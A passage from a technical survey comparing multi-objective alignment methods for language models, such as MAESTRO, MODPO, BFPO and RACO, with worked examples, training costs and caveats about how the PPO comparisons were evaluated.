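|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Weighted sum, weights adjusted in training | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat every other method in the table on both objectives. However, the same reward and cost models were used to train and score the policies, so the scores can't show whether the policies over-optimised those models. GPT-4o also judged answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 adversarial ones, and it too rated GAPO above Safe RLHF. It preferred the version of GAPO that divides by length, and the gap between the two versions was much larger than in the reward and cost models' scores.

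The table doesn't include a weighted sum with fixed weights, but a separate experiment compared one, MORLHF, with P-GAPO, which lets the user weight the normalised gradients. P-GAPO generally did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, while MORLHF did slightly better when it was 0.2 or 0.8. Combining gradients thus helped most when the objectives had nearly equal weights. Part of P-GAPO's advantage may come from normalisation, which corrects differences in scale and could also be applied to a weighted sum.

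### Averaging models trained for one objective each

Rewarded Soups trains one expert policy per objective from the same starting model, then averages the experts' parameters in the proportions the user wants. If a parameter is 0.10 in the helpfulness expert and 0.30 in the harmlessness expert, a user who wants 75% helpfulness and 25% harmlessness gets a model in which it is 0.15. With two objectives, this takes two PPO runs, however many trade-offs users ask for.

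Averaging the parameters of two experts differs from choosing between the experts at random. A network's output is a complicated function of its parameters, so a model halfway between two experts may not behave halfway between them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the experts were the two single-objective policies described earlier, one of which refused most prompts. P-GAPO and MORLHF both produced fronts that completely dominated the one Rewarded Soups produced from these experts.

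Multi-objective decoding mixes the experts' predictions instead of their parameters, and it has a firmer basis in theory. The best policy for objective $k$ alone is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_k/\beta}$. If we raise each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiply them, the reference model's powers add up to 1 and the rewards form a weighted sum:

$$\prod_k \pi_k^*(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)/\beta}$$

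This is exactly the policy that MORLHF optimizes for. But the formula applies to whole answers, and mixing the experts' probabilities one token at a time only approximates it. Every expert must also run for every token, so generating an answer with two objectives takes twice as much compute as with one.

### One policy that reads the weights from the prompt

A policy can also learn to follow whatever weights the user states. In Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, each prompt begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of the objectives. During training, MAESTRO draws random weights for each prompt and uses PPO to maximise the reward with those weights. It calculates a separate advantage for each objective and then adds the advantages, which partly offsets differences in scale between objectives.

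The weights changed how the trained policy answered a question about animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals and praised hunting. With equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer, much as the harmlessness-only policy did in the GAPO experiments.

The results depended on how often the model trained on each set of weights. In one test, the researchers compared three fixed ways of drawing the weights, and none worked well for both pairs of objectives. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness, where it produced hardly any range of trade-offs.

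MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution of weights during training. Before each PPO update, it draws a few sets of weights, has the policy answer a prompt with each set, and calculates the weighted rewards. It then draws the sets that produced low rewards more often. To keep an objective with large scores from dominating this choice, it uses a smoothed version of each answer's rank within the batch instead of the raw score.

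A low reward is an imperfect sign that the policy needs more training. In the example with answers A, B and C, a perfect policy gets a reward of 1 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. The method may therefore spend extra training on balanced weights even when the policy can't improve there. It still did better than the fixed distributions, by a modest margin for harmlessness and helpfulness and a large one for humour and helpfulness.

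The researchers compared MAESTRO with five other methods, all starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The times are for training on harmlessness and helpfulness with BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions.

| Method | What it trains | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Eleven policies, one per set of weights | 101.9 |
| Rewarded Soups | Two experts, one per objective | 18.5 |
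| Bone Soups | Two experts, each on a skewed mix of both objectives | At least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model, fine-tuned on text labelled with its rewards | 20.1 |
| Panacea | One model with the weights built into its layers | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | One model with the weights in its prompt | 9.0 |

MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives in tests with five random seeds. Bone Soups came close on humour and helpfulness. On summaries, the two objectives, brevity and faithfulness to the source, hardly conflicted, so there was little trade-off for any method to learn.

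MAESTRO matched or beat MORLHF, which is surprising because MORLHF trains a separate policy for each set of weights and, with ideal training, could not be beaten. Each MORLHF policy took about 9.3 GPU hours, slightly more than MAESTRO's entire training, so a lack of computing time per policy doesn't explain the result. Training on one set of weights may improve results on others, or the separate PPO runs may have stopped before reaching their best policies.

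Reward models produced these scores, so over-optimisation could again explain them. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the answers on harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which had done well under the original reward models, scored very badly.

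## How do pairwise methods handle several objectives, and do they beat PPO?

Many pairwise methods optimize the same kind of weighted sum as multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), while others set targets or limits for each objective. Training on fixed pairs takes much less compute than running PPO for every set of weights. Published comparisons favour pairwise methods, but few include PPO, and in those that do, it is unclear how good the PPO baseline was.

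### One pair can have two opposite labels

DPO trains on pairs of answers in which one is labelled the winner, but with two objectives, each answer may win on one. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries for quality and conciseness. The quality labels came from people, and the shorter summary always won on conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the summary that won on quality lost on conciseness.

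The simplest response is to calculate a DPO loss for each objective and add the losses with weights. Suppose the labels on a pair disagree, and the weight on the first objective is $w$. If $m$ is the DPO margin in favour of that objective's winner, the combined loss is

$$-w\log\sigma(m) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = w$. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the best margin is ln 4, or 1.39, in favour of the more helpful answer. The margin is the same whether that answer is slightly impolite or explains how to make a bomb, because a label doesn't record how large a difference is.

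### MODPO adds the other objectives to DPO's loss

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, uses a reward model to supply the missing sizes. It starts from the weighted reward that MORLHF gives to PPO. Let $r_1$ be the reward for helpfulness and $r_2$ the reward for harmlessness. The best policy for the weighted sum satisfies the same equation as in DPO:

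$$w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the helpfulness reward gives

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{1}{w}\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)\Big)$$

Now take a pair in which people judged $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels from the difference between the two rewards, and we replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training. With $h_\theta(x,y)$ as the logarithm of the ratio between that policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, the loss is

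$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l) - (1-w)\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has a factor of $1/w$ and an offset equal to the weighted difference in harmlessness. With more objectives, the offset includes all of them except the one the labels describe.

For the earlier risky question, a full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 1. The full answer leads by two points in helpfulness, so 88% of labellers find it more helpful. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so only the offset affects the prediction.

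| Weight on helpfulness | Offset | Predicted share before training | Best DPO margin for the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 62% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 88% | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | 99.97% | −1.2 |

In the first row, the prediction is below 88%, so training makes the full answer more likely. In the last row, the prediction is too high, so training makes the full answer less likely, even though most labellers chose it. The best margins equal the differences between the two answers' weighted totals, as they should.

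The last row depends on the 12% of labellers who chose the refusal. If every label favoured the full answer, MODPO would share DPO's problem and keep making that answer more likely, whatever the weight. The effect on this pair would be small, though, because the first update would be about 280 times weaker with a weight of 0.2 than with a weight of 0.8.

MODPO has the same ideal policy as MORLHF, so in theory it can't offer a better trade-off. It needs a reward model for every objective except one, and a new training run for each set of weights. Developers with two sets of preference pairs can get the reward model by running DPO on one set. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy on the harmlessness pairs and used its implicit reward in the offset. They also used this policy as the one with all the weight on harmlessness.

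### How MODPO compared with PPO

Zhou and colleagues first compared MODPO with MORLHF on safety, using the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. In a controlled version of the test, two public reward models, rather than people, labelled the pairs and scored the finished policies. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because PPO easily learns the safe strategy of refusing. With β = 0.5, MODPO had a clearer lead but moved a little further from the reference model.

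They then trained on the original human labels. GPT-4 judged the harmlessness of the answers, but its content policy prevented it from rating the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests, so an older GPT-3 model did that. MODPO's front was only slightly better than MORLHF's.

MODPO had a larger lead on questions that need long answers. Zhou and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and combined overall preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. They scored the answers with the same reward models that PPO had trained on directly, which should have favoured PPO. For a given set of weights, no policy at the same KL divergence can earn a higher weighted reward than PPO's optimal policy. MODPO did better than the trained PPO policies at about the same divergence, so these PPO runs must not have reached that optimum. The researchers suspect that two of the rewards,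 which added up +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, made PPO's gradients noisier.

MODPO also used much less compute. Training each policy took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF, and 9.4 on the question-answering task, compared with 34.0. These figures exclude reward-model training. With two objectives, MORLHF needs two reward models and MODPO needs one, and both methods can reuse their reward models for every set of weights.

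This saving is relative to running PPO once per set of weights. MAESTRO, a PPO method by Lee and colleagues, includes the weights in the prompt, and it took 9.0 GPU hours to train one policy that covered all of them. At 4.0 hours per policy, MODPO would take 12.0 hours for three sets of weights, although the two experiments used different models and data.

### MO-ODPO trains one policy on fresh answers

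Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) puts the objectives' weights in the prompt, as MAESTRO does, but updates the policy with DPO's loss. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), each training step starts by drawing random weights, rounding them to one decimal place and writing them in front of the prompt. The policy then produces two answers, and a reward model for each objective scores both. The answer with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the winner.

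For example, one answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and a second might score 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.66. With the weights reversed, the second wins by 0.84 to 0.42. The opposite labels no longer conflict, because the policy receives the weights as input. The label still doesn't record the size of the lead.

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on two tasks: helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and summarising Reddit posts, with one reward for overall quality and another for saying only what the source supports. They tested 11 sets of weights, scoring the results with the same reward models used in training. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the weights in its prompt. It did not dominate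 the front from averaging two experts trained with online DPO. Each expert scored highest on its own objective but did badly on the other.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 answers. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than those of the other methods. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one quality and at least tie on the other, and the verdict had to stay the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

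The reinforcement learning baselines used REINFORCE instead of PPO, so the study doesn't compare MO-ODPO with PPO. Its most informative comparison is with the REINFORCE policy that, like MO-ODPO, had weights in its prompt. Both methods trained on fresh answers, made two passes through the data and used the same reward models. MO-ODPO beat this policy, but by a smaller margin than it beat any other method. This suggests that the pairwise loss helped, but that much of the lead over the remaining methods came from other features, such as training one policy on many sets of weights.

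The two methods also used the same KL coefficient, but online DPO may still have moved further from the reference model, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

The distribution of the random weights mattered here too. On HH-RLHF, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a policy that behaved almost the same way for all weights.

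Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's answers under different weights often had overlapping rewards. Their method, MI-EPO, sums a DPO loss for each objective and adds a term that makes the answers depend more on the weights. When the policy generates an answer under weights of 0.8 and 0.2, MI-EPO draws another set, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and lowers the probability of the same answer under those weights. Xie and colleagues report more controllable answers and stable trade-offs. But some prompts have the same best answer for all weights. "Paris" is the most helpful answer to a question about the capital of France and is also harmless, yet the extra term still lowers its probability under the other weights.

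### BFPO replaces weights with a rule about safety

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), by Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), uses labels for whether each answer is safe and which answer is more helpful. It aims to rank safe, helpful answers first and safe, unhelpful ones second. Unsafe, unhelpful answers come third and unsafe, helpful ones last, because detailed instructions for doing harm are worse than vague ones.

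BFPO uses a squared loss like IPO's, but its target margin depends on the safety labels. The settings in the main experiment give the following targets.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target margin for the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

When both answers are safe, BFPO is the same as IPO. When the more helpful answer is unsafe, the target is negative, so training favours the other answer.

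This rule implies one score per answer, even though it isn't a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues tested four imaginary answers, ranked from most to least helpful, of which only the first and third were safe. The scores that best fit the six targets are 0.625, −0.625, 0.375 and −0.375, so greater helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. The policy trained with BFPO ranked the answers in the order of these scores, while DPO and IPO ranked them by helpfulness alone. Zhang and colleagues also prove that BFPO's loss is equivalent to RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term, and PPO could maximise that same reward.

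The main experiment started from Mistral 7B and used 30,000 helpfulness examples from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The harmlessness figures come from a classifier that judged answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful text.

| Training | AlpacaEval score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
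| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| PPO with a public reward model | 10.83 | 64.9% |
| BFPO, both | 13.33 | 95.2% |

Simply mixing the two datasets made DPO less safe than training it on helpfulness alone. But IPO, with the same mixture, did nearly as well as BFPO, so most of BFPO's lead over DPO may come from the squared loss rather than the safety rule. BFPO also drew equal numbers of examples from the two datasets for each batch. Without this balancing and with simpler targets, its share of harmless answers fell to 88.8%, slightly below IPO's, although its AlpacaEval score rose to 15.59.

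The PPO baseline used one public reward model, built on Llama 3, to score both helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model didn't separate good answers from bad ones clearly enough. This fits two earlier findings, that PPO learns slowly when the scores hardly vary and that it does badly when the reward model and policy come from different lineages. The result shows the danger of using an unsuitable reward model, but it is weak evidence of how well PPO can perform.

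A second experiment further trained Zephyr, a Mistral model already trained with DPO, on 1,500 harmful prompts. BFPO raised the model's share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO raised it to 74.4% and PPO to 65.0%. However, the same classifier supplied the safety labels for training and measured the harmlessness of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their model with Safe RLHF's Beaver and Meta's Llama 2, which were both trained with several rounds of reinforcement learning and much more data.

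| Model | AlpacaEval score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 1.00 | 71.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7.60 | 73.8 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 77.2 |

We can't learn much about the training methods from the gap in helpfulness, because Beaver started from the older Alpaca model and BFPO from Mistral. The comparison also doesn't show that BFPO can do without expensive human labels, because its safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, for which the Safe RLHF researchers paid people to label their models' answers. BFPO does show that researchers can cheaply reuse those labels to train another model.

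### MOPO sets limits on win rates

Choosing weights is difficult because few people know what 60% helpfulness and 40% safety would mean in practice. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lets developers set minimum win rates instead. Its method, MOPO, maximises the policy's win rate on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while keeping its win rate on each secondary objective above the chosen minimum. All win rates are measured against the policy that wrote the answers in the dataset.

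Let $p(y)$ be an answer's average win rate on the primary objective and $q(y)$ its win rate on a secondary one. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(p(y) + \lambda q(y))/\beta}$$

This λ is unrelated to the one in PPO's advantage estimates. MOPO raises λ when the policy falls short of the limit and lowers it when the policy exceeds the limit, much as Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on cost. At any moment, the policy is therefore trained to maximise a weighted sum of win rates instead of Bradley–Terry scores. The developer chooses the limit instead of the weight.

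Suppose a full answer wins 80% of comparisons on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, while a refusal wins 30% and 80%. If the policy must win at least 50% on harmlessness and we ignore the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response half the time and wins 55% on helpfulness. When harmlessness is weighted by λ = 5/6 and added to helpfulness, both responses have the same total.

An estimate from a finite dataset might meet the limit by chance, so MOPO uses a pessimistic estimate that gives extra weight to the data on which the policy appears to do worst. A setting controls how far this reweighting can go.

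Agnihotri and colleagues use toy problems, in which an answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, to argue for limits. DPO missed large parts of the Pareto front when trained on one objective's labels, on only the pairs where the two objectives' labels agreed, or on labels from a weighted sum of the objectives. A method with a limit came close to the front.

In one of these problems, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. A weighted sum of these is always highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, while a limit can lead to a value in between. This is the same situation as answers A, B and C in the discussion of weighted sums. At $x = 0$, always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 and −0.41, while answering 0 half the time and 1 half the time does better on both objectives, averaging 0.5 and −0.35. The example therefore supports using limits only if every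 single answer has to be a compromise.

Agnihotri and colleagues also trained language models with 7 billion parameters and report higher rewards and better Pareto fronts than the methods they compared. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) includes tests with phi-1.5, a much smaller model, and one test with three objectives.

### RACO changes the direction of each update

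RACO, the method of Chen and colleagues, addresses the same problem as GAPO, that a step can help one objective and hurt another. It calculates a DPO gradient for each objective and averages these gradients using the user's weights. It then adjusts the average to help whichever objective would benefit least, while staying within a fixed distance of the original average. Unlike MGDA, RACO still depends on the user's weights.

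Suppose a model has two parameters, and the directions that improve helpfulness and harmlessness fastest are (2, 0) and (−1, 2). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their average is (1.4, 0.4). If the adjustment can be at most 0.8 times as long as this average, the rates of improvement are as follows.

| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted | 2.0 | 2.0 |
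| Adjusted with RACO's clip | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The plain adjustment improves both objectives equally, which ignores the user's preference for helpfulness. It does so by adding a mixture of 11% helpfulness and 89% harmlessness. RACO's clip, which is unrelated to PPO's, caps each share at the user's weight. The harmlessness share falls to 0.2, and helpfulness again improves faster. (The adjusted steps are also longer than the average, which accounts for some of the improvement.)

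Chen and colleagues prove that if this training converges, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero at the final policy. RACO and the plain weighted sum can therefore stop at the same kinds of points. Any difference in the results comes from the path training takes, which can matter because a neural network has many such points. RACO, like DPO, still uses an implicit reward even though it is called "reward-free".

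The RACO experiments used Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They compared RACO with the plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that trains on fixed pairs, but not with PPO. With summary quality weighted at 0.8, all three methods improved the Llama model on quality, but only RACO also improved it on conciseness. This test measured how strongly each policy favoured the better of two existing summaries, not the quality of the summaries it wrote.

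When reward models scored the answers, RACO usually had a better Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-5.1 compared the answers, giving priority to harmlessness, RACO's win rate was 79% in one setting but below 50% in several others. The reported percentages correspond to wins and half-wins out of 83 prompts, so chance alone could move a win rate by about 11 points, and many of these comparisons are too close to call.

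### Several criteria as a game

All of these methods eventually give each answer a score or combine losses that imply one. *Preference Learning Along Multiple Criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory that keeps the comparisons on each criterion separate. It extends the game behind Nash learning, in which the solution is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the extended game, a policy has a win rate on each criterion, and the developer specifies which combinations of win rates are acceptable. The solution, called a Blackwell winner, is the policy whose win rates stay as close as possible to the acceptable set against its toughest opponent.

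Suppose a full answer beats a refusal 90% of the time on helpfulness and loses 90% of the time on harmlessness. Always giving the full answer guarantees a win rate of only 10% on harmlessness, and always refusing guarantees only 10% on helpfulness. A policy that gives each response half the time wins at least 30% on both criteria, whatever the opponent does. If the developer requires at least 30% on each, only this even mixture meets the requirement.

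This theory covers weighted sums as well as other ways of combining criteria. The researchers proved that the solution can be found by convex optimisation, so a program can compute it reliably. They also proved that estimating the win rates from a sample of comparisons is nearly as efficient as any method could be. In a user study of driving policies, people preferred the Blackwell winner to the solution based on overall preferences alone. The theory assumes a manageable list of options, but a language model has far too many possible answers for the same calculation.

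### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Base model | Data and objectives | Judges | PPO baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO on safety (Zhou and colleagues) | Alpaca 7B | BeaverTails; helpfulness and harmlessness | The labelling reward models; GPT-3 and GPT-4 | MORLHF, one run per set of weights | MODPO level or slightly ahead |
| MODPO on long answers (Zhou and colleagues) | LLaMA 7B | QA-Feedback; overall preference and one other quality | Reward models used in training | MORLHF, with detailed rewards added up at the end | MODPO ahead |
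| BFPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF; helpfulness and safety | AlpacaEval and a safety classifier | One public reward model for both objectives | BFPO well ahead |
| MO-ODPO (Gupta and colleagues) | PaLM 2, two small sizes | HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries; two objectives each | Reward models used in training; Gemini 1.0 Ultra | **None** (REINFORCE) | MO-ODPO ahead of REINFORCE |
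| RACO (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | Reddit summaries and BeaverTails; two objectives each | Reward models; GPT-5.1 | **None** | RACO mostly ahead of other offline methods |

Only MODPO and BFPO were compared with PPO, and the MODPO comparison is more useful because MODPO and PPO optimized the same weighted sum. But Xu and colleagues found on programming problems that PPO's results depend heavily on its settings, so a modest lead over one PPO setup could disappear if PPO were better tuned. Gupta and colleagues also cite later experiments in which MODPO had only limited success in aligning different objectives.

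When the same reward model trains and grades a policy, its scores can't reveal over-optimisation, so they may favour whichever method optimises harder. Language-model judges are more independent, but they can favour long answers. The leads in these comparisons were often smaller when language models judged. MODPO's lead on safety became marginal, and RACO's disappeared in some settings. None of the comparisons in the table used human judges for the final answers.

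All the models with published sizes have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models had much less trouble learning helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a method that mainly relieves this conflict may help a large model less. Two objectives are also the easiest case. With steps of 0.1, there are 11 sets of weights for two objectives but 286 for four, so the compute needed to train a policy for each set would grow quickly for both MODPO and MORLHF.

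### What working with pairs contributes

MODPO saves computing time because it trains on fixed answers, as DPO does. MO-ODPO, like PPO, benefits from training on fresh answers, but generating them takes up most of the time that MODPO saves.

BFPO's rule and MOPO's limits are ways of combining objectives that don't depend on DPO's or IPO's loss. PPO can maximise a product of safety and helpfulness or adjust a multiplier during training. To test whether pairs themselves help, researchers would have to give PPO and a pairwise method the same rule, reward models, fresh answers and computing time. The closest comparison is between MO-ODPO and REINFORCE with weights in the prompt, where the pairwise method had a small lead.

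The clearest benefit of pairwise methods is that developers can use human comparisons directly. RACO needs no reward models for its objectives, and BFPO needs only a helpfulness label for each pair and a safety label for each answer. This removes some sources of error, such as reward models with mismatched scales, but the labels don't record how much the two answers differ. MODPO recovers this information for all but one objective by using reward models.

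### What PPO can do more easily

PPO can use a new reward without new preference pairs. Suppose a developer wants a model to cite its sources and writes a program that checks for citations. PPO can add the program's score to the reward. MODPO can also add the score to its offset, and Zhou and colleagues show that in theory the method works even if all the preference labels are random. But if no answer in the dataset cites a source, the program gives every answer the same score and MODPO learns nothing about citations. PPO can learn from the first few citations the policy happens to write.

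PPO can also enforce a limit on the policy's current behaviour, as in Safe RLHF. MOPO estimates win rates from a fixed dataset, so it needs a pessimistic estimate. If the policy starts to write a kind of harmful answer that the dataset doesn't contain, MOPO's estimate won't change, while a cost model may detect the harm, depending on how accurate it is.

RLOO, GRPO and online DPO share these two advantages because they also train on fresh answers. PPO's value model also lets it use rewards that arrive partway through an answer. In the test of MODPO on long answers, the rewards for relevance and factual accuracy could score each part of a sentence separately. Zhou and colleagues added them up and gave PPO the total at the end, to simplify training and make the comparison with MODPO fair. This removed information that PPO could have used to identify the sentence containing the invented fact.
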